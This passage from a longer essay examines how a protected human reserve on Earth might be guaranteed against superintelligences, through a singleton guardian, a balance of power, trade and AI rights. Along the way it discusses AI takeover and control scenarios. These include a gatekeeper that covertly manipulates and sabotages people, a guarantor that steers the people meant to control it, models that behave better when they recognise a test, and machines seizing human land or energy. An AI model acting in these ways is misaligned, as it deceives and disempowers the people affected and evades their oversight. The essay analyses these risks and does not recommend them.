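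Shulman and Bostrom distinguish teaching children values from engineering their desires before birth. The same distinction applies to a reserve, which could fairly teach its children to value an ordinary human life, as long as they also learned what they were missing. If it edited embryos so that nobody ever wanted to leave, the residents' contentment would not be evidence of whether the terms were fair. MIT IDE's interview with Hanson includes the opposite advice, to consider raising children to be willing and ready to emigrate to the ems' civilisation.

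A free right to leave addresses part of the complaint. Someone who wants to explore space or become an upload could leave Earth, and a government that treated residents badly would lose them. The severance payment in Moravec's exit clause matters because a right to leave is of little use to someone who cannot afford the journey. An adult who stayed on these terms would have given a kind of consent to the reserve.

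A right to leave Earth would be only weak evidence that residents consent to its rules. Young children could not use the right, and by the time they could, their upbringing would have shaped what they wanted. Leaving might also require conversion into a machine, which nobody could try temporarily before deciding. An emigrant's children would be born outside with no claim to Earth. The right also would not help a resident who wants to stay and change one rule, such as a woman with a failing memory who needs slightly more enhancement than the law allows.

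Families would have the hardest choices. If a man's daughter became an upload and ran at a thousand times human speed, a week between phone calls would be 19 years for her. She could slow down to talk to him, but she might fall behind her colleagues. If she left an altered copy on Earth, as Moravec suggested, her father would have a slightly different version of her, but the daughter who left would still lose him.

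A right to return would help more than any of this. If medicine could rebuild a biological body from a recording, as Moravec imagined, an emigrant could come back by giving up her enhancements and living in one again. The reserve would have to check that she had brought back no dangerous abilities or hidden instructions. Human border officials could not examine a mind that had spent thousands of subjective years among superintelligences, so they would have to trust the guarantor to do it.

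## Could a single superintelligence guarantee the reserve?

The reserve's guardian would have to examine returning emigrants, inspect computers on Earth, and stop minds that no human army could fight. A sovereign superintelligence, a single AI that acts on its own authority and no rival can overrule, might do all of this. The genie in Baum and Owe's thought experiment is close to such an AI, and because it grants only one wish, nobody could use a second wish to correct the first.

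### The Sysop and its successors

Yudkowsky (2001) described the best-known version in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, long before he became famous for opposing superintelligence. He imagined a benevolent "Sysop", or system operator, that would run underneath everything else in the Solar System, as an operating system runs underneath the programs on a computer. People could do as they liked with their own property unless they tried to hurt someone with it. For example, a man who tried to turn some of his matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

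Yudkowsky wanted a single power because he thought independent ones would not stay peaceful. He argued that if every new superintelligence ran its own community, one would eventually be an aggressor and take over everyone it could reach. If one superintelligence in a hundred were an aggressor, the chance of creating 300 without getting one would be about 5%. Impregnable defences would prevent the conquest, but they would also let a tyrant torture trillions of digital minds without anyone being able to intervene.

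A human reserve might be a by-product of this system. Yudkowsky thought the Sysop would probably let everyone choose between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on "Old Earth", where the Sysop would remain unobtrusively to prevent such things as someone tormenting an AI on a home computer. He thought it would seem fair to leave Earth to those who stayed if their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Earth has about one part in 333,000 of that mass, most of which is in the Sun, so 18,000 people out of six billion would have been enough. If the Sun didn't count, it would have taken about 13 million.

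In his plan, the refuge would exist only if people wanted it, and the AI would judge whether a Sysop was a good idea. He accepted that a Sysop would be a bad idea if no single entity could be trusted with so much power. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post, describes him presenting the plan to an audience of five at a conference in about 2001, and contrasts it with his later call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

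In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls a power of this kind a "singleton". He defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom was interested in preventing arms races and a wasteful rush to colonise space, and he did not propose a singleton to guard a human homeland, but an agency that allocates territory could reserve some for biological humans.

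In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also distinguished a "sovereign", an AI that pursues its goals without waiting for orders, from a "genie", which carries out one command and then waits for another. A sovereign is not necessarily powerful. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to his chapter, points out that an AI working in an office could be one. To guarantee a reserve, an AI would need a singleton's power as well as a sovereign's independence.

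The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something weaker and temporary. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) describes an AI about as far above people as people are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would change itself very little and hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Humanity would use the time to work out what kind of superintelligence it wanted. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever. Goertzel hoped that people who wanted to remain ordinary humans could do so, but he did not design the Nanny to protect a homeland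 from digital minds outside it.

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes several futures with one superintelligence in charge, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute. These scenarios are not recommendations, and none is about a reserve, though a reserve's founders could adapt some of them.

| Scenario | What the AI does | Main drawback for people |
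|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | Openly runs society, with strict rules on matters such as births and weapons | Life is pleasant, but many find it pointless |
| Protector god | Secretly improves people's lives while they feel in control | It allows some preventable suffering so as to stay hidden |
| Gatekeeper | Stops anyone from building another superintelligence, and otherwise interferes as little as possible | It would not prevent suffering, or even extinction |
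| Zookeeper | Keeps some humans alive | They feel like zoo animals |

The gatekeeper would ban superintelligence everywhere, leaving nobody to settle the rest of space. For it to guard a reserve, the founders would have to limit the ban to the area inside the border. The zookeeper is more of a warning. It might keep out every digital mind and feed everyone well, as a good guarantor would, but it would do so for its own purposes, and the residents could not make it stop.

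### What the guarantor would have to do

A guarantor would first need a charter defining the border, the people it should protect, the threats it should stop and the methods it could use. Goertzel wanted to program such goals in explicitly. He admitted that this might be much harder in an AI whose designers did not really understand how it worked, but he expected the first advanced AI to have explicit goals. Today's leading systems acquire their goals in training, so the harder case applies to them.

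Yudkowsky wanted an AI that understood what its makers meant, so that it could correct mistakes in their instructions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he revised the goal so that the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. This might be a wise instruction, but it would not guarantee people a home, because the AI might conclude that better-informed people would not want a reserve.

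The guarantor would then have to notice threats in time. Light from an approaching object reaches the observer before the object does, and the gap between them is the warning:

*Warning time = distance × (1/v − 1/c)*

Suppose a guarantor on Earth first detected an approaching object by light that left it at Neptune's distance. If the object were moving at half the speed of light, the guarantor would have about four hours to respond. At 99% of the speed of light, it would have two and a half minutes. A human committee could not meet, understand the danger and approve a response in that time, so the guarantor would need authority to act alone.

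To guarantee the reserve, a single superintelligence would also have to stay stronger than everyone outside it. Bostrom and Shulman point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that a society with access to the resources of space could quickly dwarf one without it, and could then coerce it with little effort. A superintelligence that had only Earth's energy would eventually lose to neighbours who could use the Sun's. To keep its lead, it would have to take a large share of the resources outside the reserve or limit how fast anyone else could grow.

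Bostrom notes that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. A sovereign superintelligence could therefore guarantee a small reserve only by controlling a much larger region around it, which would end the "absolute freedom" that Moravec promised his emigrants. Digital minds that were already powerful would have little reason to accept this control, so founders would probably need to put the guarantor in place before such minds existed.

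Distance would make control harder. A guarantor on Earth would wait 200 years for an answer from a colony 100 light years away, so it would need deputies who could act without asking. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that exact copies of a mind committed to enforcing a law could make institutions extremely stable. Copies that spent centuries apart might still come to interpret the law differently.

A singleton might also face threats that would destroy it whatever it did, according to Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on a personal blog. If so, even a perfectly loyal guarantor could only delay the end of the reserve.

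Inside the border, the guarantor would have to inspect residents' computers to stop anyone from creating a rival. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to a machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and forget everything else. Its code could be public. If this worked, the reserve could admit well-behaved uploads without trusting them. But better cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

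Tegmark's gatekeeper would use subtler methods. It might begin by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination, then discourage or distract researchers trying to build a superintelligence, and finally sabotage their work or erase their memories of it. Residents might never notice the interference, and they could never be sure that the gatekeeper hadn't caused their dislike of AI.

Finally, the guarantor would have to preserve its charter while upgrading itself to keep up with the minds outside. There is good reason to expect it to try, because an AI that cared about protecting Earth would judge each upgrade by its current values and avoid any that made it stop caring. A peaceful man would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people for the same reason. But the AI might make a mistake. If it upgraded itself once a day for 1,000 years, and each upgrade had even a one-in-a-million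 chance of damaging the charter, the chance that at least one of the roughly 365,000 upgrades would do so is about 31%.

Yudkowsky suggested a simple check for AIs still under development. An AI that normally made 1,000 improvements to itself a day would stop and call its programmers once it had made 50,000 that nobody had checked. If the total still reached 51,000, it would shut down. He called a hard-coded version a makeshift safeguard, and thought that a more mature AI would keep to such a rule only if it agreed with the reasons for it. Even a guarantor that agreed could be unable to risk pausing, because its rivals would go on improving while humans tried to understand what it had done.

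Goertzel's Nanny would avoid this problem by hardly upgrading at all. He compared it to an intelligent person who supervises a room full of chimps and would notice if one started to build something dangerous. That is plausible while the Nanny is more intelligent than everything around it. Goertzel also dismissed the worry that it would start to seek power, arguing that it would have no equals to compete with unless someone got past its defences or it met alien minds. But a reserve's guarantor would have such competitors from the start, because it would exist to keep out digital minds that were free to improve.

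### How it could fail

A badly worded charter could do harm even if the guarantor followed it perfectly. An instruction to keep residents safe might lead the guarantor to forbid mountaineering, and an instruction to keep Earth as it was might lead it to stop people from curing malaria. The founders could ask for a preview of the guarantor's plans, but *Superintelligence 15* argues that this probably wouldn't reveal subtle errors. The guarantor would have to leave out nearly everything about a long and complicated future, and if it misunderstood what people valued, it would not know which details to include.

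Goertzel proposed requiring the AI Nanny to listen when thoughtful people warned that it might be misinterpreting its goals, though he conceded that it might misinterpret this requirement too.

The guarantor's goals could also drift. Goertzel and Yudkowsky both reject the idea that power would corrupt an AI as it corrupts people, because that weakness came from human evolution and an AI need not share it. They may be right about greed and ambition, but a charter's effect can change without either. After 1,000 years of permitted medical improvements, the residents might be so unlike the founders that the guarantor had to decide whether they were still biological humans. If it decided they were not, it could expel everyone on Earth while believing it had kept its promise.

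The guarantor's makers might capture it by adding a secret override that made it obey only them. Goertzel replied that they would have good reason not to, since people who suspected an override might kidnap and torture them for the password. This is not very reassuring, because anyone who had the password could use the most powerful AI in the world to protect themselves. His better answer was to develop the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process. Bostrom and Shulman likewise want several parties to supervise and control any autonomous AI security force, so that nobody can use it to stage a coup.

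An agreement with digital minds would raise a different risk of capture. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AIs that two parties build to enforce an agreement between them. If the parties design one together, the more sophisticated party might hide a flaw that the other cannot find. It may be safer for the less sophisticated party to design the bot and the other to inspect it. In a negotiation with superintelligences, humans would design the bot, but they might not be able to build one capable enough to guard a planet. This is another reason to settle the charter early.

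Even an honest guarantor would be hard to trust. Bostrom and Shulman note that humans could not easily verify that an AI was trustworthy, especially if it could think strategically. Experts who did verify it would still have to convince everyone else. As of late 2026, developers cannot reliably verify the trustworthiness of even their own models, which are much weaker than any guarantor would be. They test how a model behaves and study parts of its internal workings, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. There is also no safe way to test what an AI would do once nobody could stop it.

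If the guarantor went wrong, people would have nowhere to appeal. Bostrom observes that when one country is badly run, other countries limit the damage. They may overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or show its people that something better is possible. None of this would help people under a bad singleton. The right to leave the reserve would also lose much of its value, since emigrants would find the same guarantor in charge outside.

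In Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship, people who want more freedom keep quiet because challenging the machine would be suicidal. Under his protector god, many people would not know there was anyone to complain to. Goertzel replied only "Oops" when he considered what would happen if a person noticed a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny took control, when nobody could undo the mistake.

A charter could create a human court and require the guarantor to obey it. The court could help a well-meaning guarantor by pointing out its mistakes, but it could not stop a deliberate betrayal because it could not force the guarantor to comply.

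### Could anyone amend the charter?

Votes to lift the limits on AI are one case of a wider dilemma about whether people should be able to change the charter. If they could, digital minds that wanted Earth would need to persuade only one generation of residents. But a charter that nobody could change would make its founders' mistakes permanent, and founders in 1800 might well have included slavery.

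Tegmark describes the same problem for people who try to control a superintelligence over many generations. A utopia can become a dystopia if their goals drift too much, but they may fail to adapt to new technology if their goals drift too little. His example is the Catholic Church, which he calls the only organisation to have lasted two millennia. Some critics say it has changed too little, and others say it has lost its way.

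Goertzel's time limit is one way to let people correct old mistakes. If they still did not know what to do next after 200 years, they could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with different terms. But a reserve that lasted 10,000 years would need about 50 renewals, and anyone who hoped to take Earth would know the date of each one long in advance.

Another possibility is to keep an old copy of the guarantor. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a digital mind could approve or veto changes to it after seeing their effects. A copy from the year the reserve was founded could review each upgrade and proposed amendment, and might catch accidental drift. But it would share every error in the original charter, and after a few centuries it might no longer understand what it was reviewing.

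Giving residents a vote would help only if they decided for themselves how to use it. Like the companies in Moravec's plan, a guarantor could steer the people meant to control it, and so get them to demand an amendment it wanted. Bostrom and Shulman propose limiting people's exposure to extremely persuasive AIs, but the guarantor would have to apply that limit to itself, and residents would have no independent way to check that it had.

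Bostrom and Shulman generally advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, particularly ones that might remove the wish to reverse them. For a reserve, this suggests making only a few rules permanent, to protect what people could not recover once it was lost. The charter might permanently forbid the guarantor to kill residents, expel them or let anyone dismantle the planet, and leave the rules on medicine, births and uploads to a slow human voting process. This seems to be the best available compromise. It limits the founders' permanent mistakes, but any mistake in the permanent rules would concern the most important subjects, and the guarantor would still have to decide who counted as a resident.

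### Why stop at guarding Earth?

An AI that could safely do all this could do far more for people than guard a border, so using it only for that would be a huge waste. Yudkowsky hoped that a friendly superintelligence would end involuntary pain and death and allow endless growth for every human being. An AI limited to guarding the border might not be easier to build safely, either. *Nanny AI*, an online reference page, reports an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI.

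Goertzel disagreed, because the Nanny would not have to keep its goals intact through radical self-improvement, which he considered the really difficult part. His argument has some force for a caretaker on a planet with no other superintelligences. But the guarantor of a reserve would have to keep pace with the minds outside, so it would have to keep its goals intact while radically improving itself.

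A narrow duty still has advantages. People who disagree about what makes a good life might agree that nobody should take Earth from them. Tegmark suggests that religious believers who object to building a godlike AI might accept a gatekeeper that leaves people in charge of their own affairs. Developers would also have less to specify, since the gatekeeper's goal is much simpler than "make everyone happy".

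But a gatekeeper with such a simple goal would let people starve, or kill each other with an engineered disease, as long as they did not build a superintelligence. Founders would surely want it to prevent extinction, and then perhaps famine and tyranny as well. Each addition would require more judgement about what is good for people and bring the AI closer to being a benevolent dictator. A narrow duty would not make the AI less powerful, so a mistake in a short charter could be as deadly as one in a long charter. The argument that a narrow duty would help people reach agreement is therefore stronger than the argument that it would make the AI safe.

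If people managed to build an AI that fully shared their interests, it could keep biological humans safe wherever they lived, so they would no longer need a border for protection. Some might still want a planet of their own, and Yudkowsky thought they should be able to have one. He called them "pedestrians", people who choose to stay within human limits when they could exceed them, and whom nobody has the right to harm. For them the reserve would be like a town that bans cars. The AI could be flexible about the rules, and could let an uploaded grandmother go on living with her family if they all wanted it.

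## Could law, trade or a balance of power guarantee it?

A single superintelligence would be a dangerous guarantor because nobody could overrule it. The alternative is an arrangement that needs no ruler because everyone strong enough to break it would lose by doing so. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, and a reserve that was part of one would last as long as no party could do better by changing its own behaviour while the others kept to theirs.

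### Dividing Earth into zones

Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" is a future of this kind. Many superintelligences compete on Earth, and their only law is the protection of private property. In machine zones, they run factories and computers, leave no biological life, and try to put every atom to its most efficient use. People, robots, uploads and cyborgs mingle in mixed zones. Human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and any machine with general intelligence at or above human level. These zones exist because groups of people agreed early on that nobody could sell property there to non-humans.

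Compared with the machines, people in the human-only zones are poorer than a homeless beggar is compared with Bill Gates. They still live more comfortably than most people do today, with little poverty and cures for most diseases. They have nothing to sell that the machines need, but this does them little harm because their economy is largely separate. Land in the mixed zones is extremely expensive because it is the only thing people own that machines want to buy. Most landowners there have sold a small part of their land for an income that will support them and their descendants forever.

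Tegmark doubts that this would last. He sees no reason why rival superintelligences would stay evenly matched for thousands of years, since they might merge or the smartest might take over. He also asks why they would respect the property of people they did not need. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has suggested that AIs will respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that even people, who do feel gratitude, use birth control, although it stops them from passing on the DNA that created them.

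Even law-abiding machines could end up with the land. They could persuade owners to sell, and tempt residents of the human-only zones to campaign to lift the ban on sales. Someone who hated machines might still sell a field to save a sick child. Birth rates might also fall among people who were educated, entertained and busy, and Tegmark thinks this could end humanity within a few thousand years.

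Private property rights are also not enough to govern neighbours who share a planet. Tegmark points out that they would let someone use his own computer to torture an uploaded copy of an enemy. They might not stop a machine zone's waste heat from overheating a human zone either, unless courts treated that heat as a kind of trespass.

### Would machines keep a law that protects people?

Hanson answers the doubt about human property in *Prefer Law to Values* by comparing living among robots to moving to a foreign country. An emigrant would look for work, cheap goods and safety from theft, and would care much less about the locals' answers to a survey about their values. So while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be skilled, law-abiding partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in, because retirees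 have few skills to offer and mainly need their neighbours to respect their property.

Hanson adds the condition that the robots use the same law among themselves. This could protect people who had no power of their own. Digital minds would own things and make contracts, so they would need some way to settle disputes. If a human title to Earth rested on the same rules as a machine's title to an asteroid, a machine that seized Earth would make every other owner's property less secure.

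Such a law would not require everyone to want the same things. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* suggests that the fear of robots with different values may come partly from our distant ancestors' fear of strangers. People have since learned to live with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work as long as the strangers are similar enough to use them.

A world of superintelligences might have property rights that humans could not use. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an online essay from October 2025, describes a Solar System with something like property rights, where AIs and uploads coordinate by methods that ordinary humans are too slow to take part in. If contracts ran to a billion clauses and trials lasted a millisecond, people would need a machine lawyer to defend their claim to Earth, and could not tell whether the lawyer was any good.

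*Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers when theft would pay. At first glance, a being with the power to take a person's property would do so if:

*Value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the person would produce with it*

Once people produce nothing that machines want, machines gain nothing by trading with them, and people are safe only if machines would lose more than they gained by taking their property. A shared law could increase that loss, because other owners would stop trusting the thief or join forces to punish it. The essay's author had expected law to protect people only while AIs were about as weak as humans, but came to partly agree with Hanson.

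Machines could seize human property without alarming other owners by denying property rights only to humans. Other owners would be alarmed only if they couldn't tell where the exception would stop, and "biological humans" is a very clear category. The United States made a similar exception in the nineteenth century, when it upheld its citizens' land titles while breaking treaties that guaranteed land to Native American nations. Hanson's argument is therefore more convincing about a single thief than about machines acting together.

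Founders could make the exception harder to make. If the machines' property depended on the same courts and land registry, or if uploads with human relatives owned a stake in Earth, seizing Earth would hurt many digital minds. Obsolescence might also help, because a mind that expected next year's models to outclass it would have a selfish reason to defend a rule that protects the weak.

The law would also have to be far more stable than any that humans have had. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property were as frequent as in the past, but in the time experienced by fast digital minds, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If minds running at 1,000 times human speed experienced one every 200 years, there would be five every calendar year.

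With no ruler, the machines would have to enforce the law against one another, much as Moravec's police clauses would make lawful companies suppress an outlaw. That requires a balance of power in which no machine could defeat the rest. Earth might be safe as long as each machine would rather leave it alone than let a rival have it. But if the planet were worth having, they could all gain by dividing it. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to make agreements easier to enforce, which would help machines keep a treaty to divide Earth as well as one to protect it.

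### A majority that wants to keep the promise

Digital minds would be less likely to divide Earth among themselves if most of them wanted humans to keep it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority have good lives, want to preserve an arrangement that suits both sides, and design later generations to want the same.

These minds would have little cause to rebel, and they would uphold the rules even when they could gain by breaking them. The reserve could survive if one of them changed its mind. If the reserve depended on a single guarantor, it could not. The plan would still fail if they all shared a flaw, which is a real danger if many are copies of one another.

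A majority is also easy to lose when minds can copy themselves. Suppose 99% of digital minds supported the reserve, but the other 1% copied themselves faster. If the ratio of dissenters to supporters grew by 1% a month, the dissenters would catch up in about 38 years. At 10% a month, they would catch up in about four years.

The supporters would therefore have to limit copying throughout the region from which anyone could threaten Earth. But a majority that controlled everyone else's reproduction would nearly be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which can be a republic as well as a machine. Power would still be central, though this arrangement would probably be safer than a single superintelligence because its members could argue with one another.

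The plan also calls for digital minds to support privileges for people who may contribute nothing. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to the protection that societies give, at some expense, to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. They think the case is stronger if the digital minds agree, but agreement is weak evidence of fair treatment when their makers designed them to agree. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, all of whom had consented. The founders would need to check for themselves that the minds' lives were good.

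### What comparative advantage leaves out

Trade might protect people even if machines felt no loyalty to them, as long as the machines gained more from trading with people than from replacing them. People who hope for this often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

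| Country | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. If each makes its own, Freedonia works for 26 hours (18 + 8) and Sylvania for 50 (30 + 20).

Suppose instead that Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns in exchange for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia now makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Both countries still have 30 of each, but Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania has saved five.

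Freedonia and Sylvania both gain from trade because they give up different amounts of one product to make the other. In the time Freedonia needs to make a hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Any exchange rate between those two figures benefits both countries, and here they trade two buns for each hot dog.

This calculation compares trading with leaving each other alone, and leaves out conquest. Freedonia gains one hour by trading. If taking Sylvania's land would save it three hours, after subtracting the hours spent on the war, it would gain more by conquest. The Sylvanians could then lose their country even though the principle of comparative advantage still held.

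Yudkowsky adds that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour remains available. Workers have to eat, and their work may be worth less than it costs to keep them alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work didn't always cover the cost of their hay, and some were slaughtered for glue.

People need sunlight to work because they eat crops. Crops usually store 1% or less of the sunlight that falls on them as food, while a good solar panel turns about 20% into electricity. If the field that feeds one person were covered with solar panels, it could supply computers with at least 20 times as much power as it provides in food. For trade alone to save that person, her work would have to be worth more to the machines than anything they could do with that power. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if people could make better use of Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence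 could, judged by what the superintelligence values.

### Could AI rights make peace more profitable?

Trade could still help while people have something to sell. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They argue that present law encourages conflict because an AI's owner can switch it off or reprogram it if its goals turn out to be wrong. A capable AI would therefore have a reason to resist, and people would have a reason to defeat it before it could do so.

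In their model, each side gets 3,000 points if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if they both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

A contract not to attack would be useless, because no victim would be left to sue after a breach. Smaller contracts are easier to enforce. If an AI agreed to design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, a court could hold either side to the deal. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 points from every such exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking.

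The result depends on how much each side values future exchanges. If each side valued the next exchange 0.06% less than the current one, an endless series of exchanges would be worth only 5,000 points (3 ÷ 0.0006), no more than a successful attack. With a steeper discount, trade would be worth less than the attack, however long it continued. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small.

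Trust would matter too, because a side that expected to be attacked would still do better to attack than to trade. The model also works only if the exchanges have no known end. If both sides could foresee the year people would run out of things to sell, the AI could plan to attack then, and people might attack first.

Salib and Goldstein accept that the protection would fail once human labour had no value. They think this could take a long time, depending on which resources machines are short of. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible and which is short of computer chips. It might pay people to look after its servers even if its robots could do the job better, because a chip used to control a robot can't be used to find primes. But if the AI was short of energy, employing people would waste it, since they need energy to stay alive and do the work less efficiently.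 The AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

That is discouraging for a reserve beside a Dyson swarm, because a civilisation that builds such a swarm is probably short of energy. Salib and Goldstein also warn against giving AIs the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their abilities private, because a sudden change in strength could make an attack worthwhile. In space, Moravec's emigrants would be free to do all three.

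Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence may not apply to trade between humans and digital minds, which could think a thousand times faster and live without food.

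People might strengthen their position with what Salib and Goldstein call a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources AIs value if the AIs took over. This could deter AIs that still relied on factories on Earth. But living near such a system would be alarming, and it would stop working as a deterrent once the factories had moved to space. AI rights therefore seem more useful for keeping the peace while people negotiate a reserve than for protecting it centuries later.

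### Losing the land without a fight

Machines could gain the land through ordinary competition, without attacking. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because those institutions need people's work. A government that relies on taxes from wages has to keep its citizens productive, but it would have much less reason to listen to them if its revenue came from AI companies instead. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence law and culture.

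The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but lose nearly all their influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. A successful reserve would be a pleasant form of relative disempowerment. But residents with a negligible share of the world's wealth would have little say if someone wanted to change the reserve's terms.

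*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes some generous assumptions, including that the AIs are fairly kind, that defences stop any one of them from suddenly taking over, and that an early agreement protects Earth. It still guesses that within 10 to 80 years most biological humans would die, die out or become uploads, not always with clear consent. It considers a period as long as 80 years very unrealistic.

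The reason is natural selection. Some digital minds would try to gather as much matter and energy as possible, and their descendants would tend to do the same. While the Solar System still had unclaimed material, kinder minds could spare Earth without falling far behind. Once that material ran out, sparing Earth would put them at a disadvantage.

Even a well-meaning mind would be tempted. The essay gives an example from Factorio, a computer game about building up industry on an alien planet. Its author tried hard not to harm the native creatures, but the only oil fields in sight were in the middle of one of their colonies. The author thought about how convenient it would be if the colony weren't there, and eventually found oil elsewhere, though it took a lot of time.

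The range of 10 to 80 years is a guess, and the essay acknowledges great uncertainty. Selection could also favour minds that leave Earth alone, if other minds reliably punished anyone who interfered with it. The essay accepts that a coalition of AIs could probably solve the problem, but only while minds that cared about it were still the strongest. A one-year delay might be hundreds or thousands of years in their subjective time. People would therefore have to create Shulman and Bostrom's contented majority very early for it to work.

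Residents could also lose their land through a sensible-looking tax. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, an essay from March 2026, makes this argument about land value taxes in general. Economists like these taxes because owners can't respond by producing less land. But a community centre has to pay as much as a profitable business would on the same site. A self-supporting community pays little income tax, because little money comes in from outside, but it still has to pay the land tax, so it must find customers or leave.

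The essay does not apply this to machines, but machines could make the effect extreme. Suppose a village earns $1 million a year from its land, and a computing company would pay $100 million a year to use it. A tax of 10% of the market rent would be $10 million, ten times the village's income. The villagers would have to sell, and by the usual economic measure the sale would count as an improvement.

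### Land that nobody can sell

*Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* also argues that some protections work only if they are not for sale at any price. For example, a country that gives up some of its territory makes its promise to defend the rest less credible. The essay describes strong property rights as a clear line that people can unite to defend.

A reserve could draw that line by making its land inalienable, so that no resident could sell to an outsider. One sale might do little harm, but if residents sold 1% of the remaining land every year, half of it would be gone in 69 years and only 0.004% would be left after 1,000. The ban would also have to cover mortgages and long leases, since a machine with a 999-year lease has nearly everything a buyer would. The reserve would also have to avoid basing land taxes on the price outsiders would pay.

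Residents could go further and own the land in common, with each family entitled to use its part but not to sell it. Conn explains that in another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "egalitarian utopia", humans, cyborgs and uploads live together peacefully because they have abolished property and guaranteed everyone an income. A reserve would need to abolish only private ownership of land. Common ownership would prevent a buyer from acquiring the land one owner at a time, but residents could still decide collectively to sell it. Very persuasive machines might then need to win only one vote or corrupt one board of trustees.

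A ban on sales would be easier to keep if nobody was desperate to break it. An endowment outside the reserve could pay for the medicine that the parent with a sick child needs. Bostrom and Shulman propose several minimum shares for people in a good future, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. They first propose that everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life. They then propose that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, or roughly 1 million to 100 million stars each on Ord's figures. Finally, they propose that humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction of everything, perhaps 10%, spread widely among people. A tiny part of any such endowment could buy all the medicine on Earth.

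Existing law would not secure an endowment in space. Bostrom and Shulman warn that today's territorial and property arrangements are not a stable framework, because nearly all future resources lie beyond Earth, and they want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty. On Earth, a ban on selling land would protect residents from sales they might regret, but it could not stop machines from seizing the land, so the reserve would still need digital minds willing and able to defend it.

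## Would AIs that do not care about humans leave Earth alone anyway?

A reserve would need no defenders if AIs had no use for Earth, and some optimists about AI expect this. They argue that AIs will go to space because nearly all matter and energy is there, and will give up almost nothing by sparing Earth because it is such a small part of the total.

The German AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has made this argument for years. In Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert* (2017), he says AIs "will see little point in getting stuck to our bit of the biosphere" and will have colonised the Milky Way in a couple of million years. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he says this expansion is why he is "not worried at all". TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, a report on one of his speeches, adds that Earth receives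 less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

Schmidhuber also expects AIs to find people dull. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in each other, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs. People are cleverer than ants but have not set out to kill them all, and ants still vastly outnumber us. The ant comparison is a good reply to the fear that AIs will hate people, but it is less reassuring about whether they would leave us our land, because builders destroy ants' nests without hating ants.

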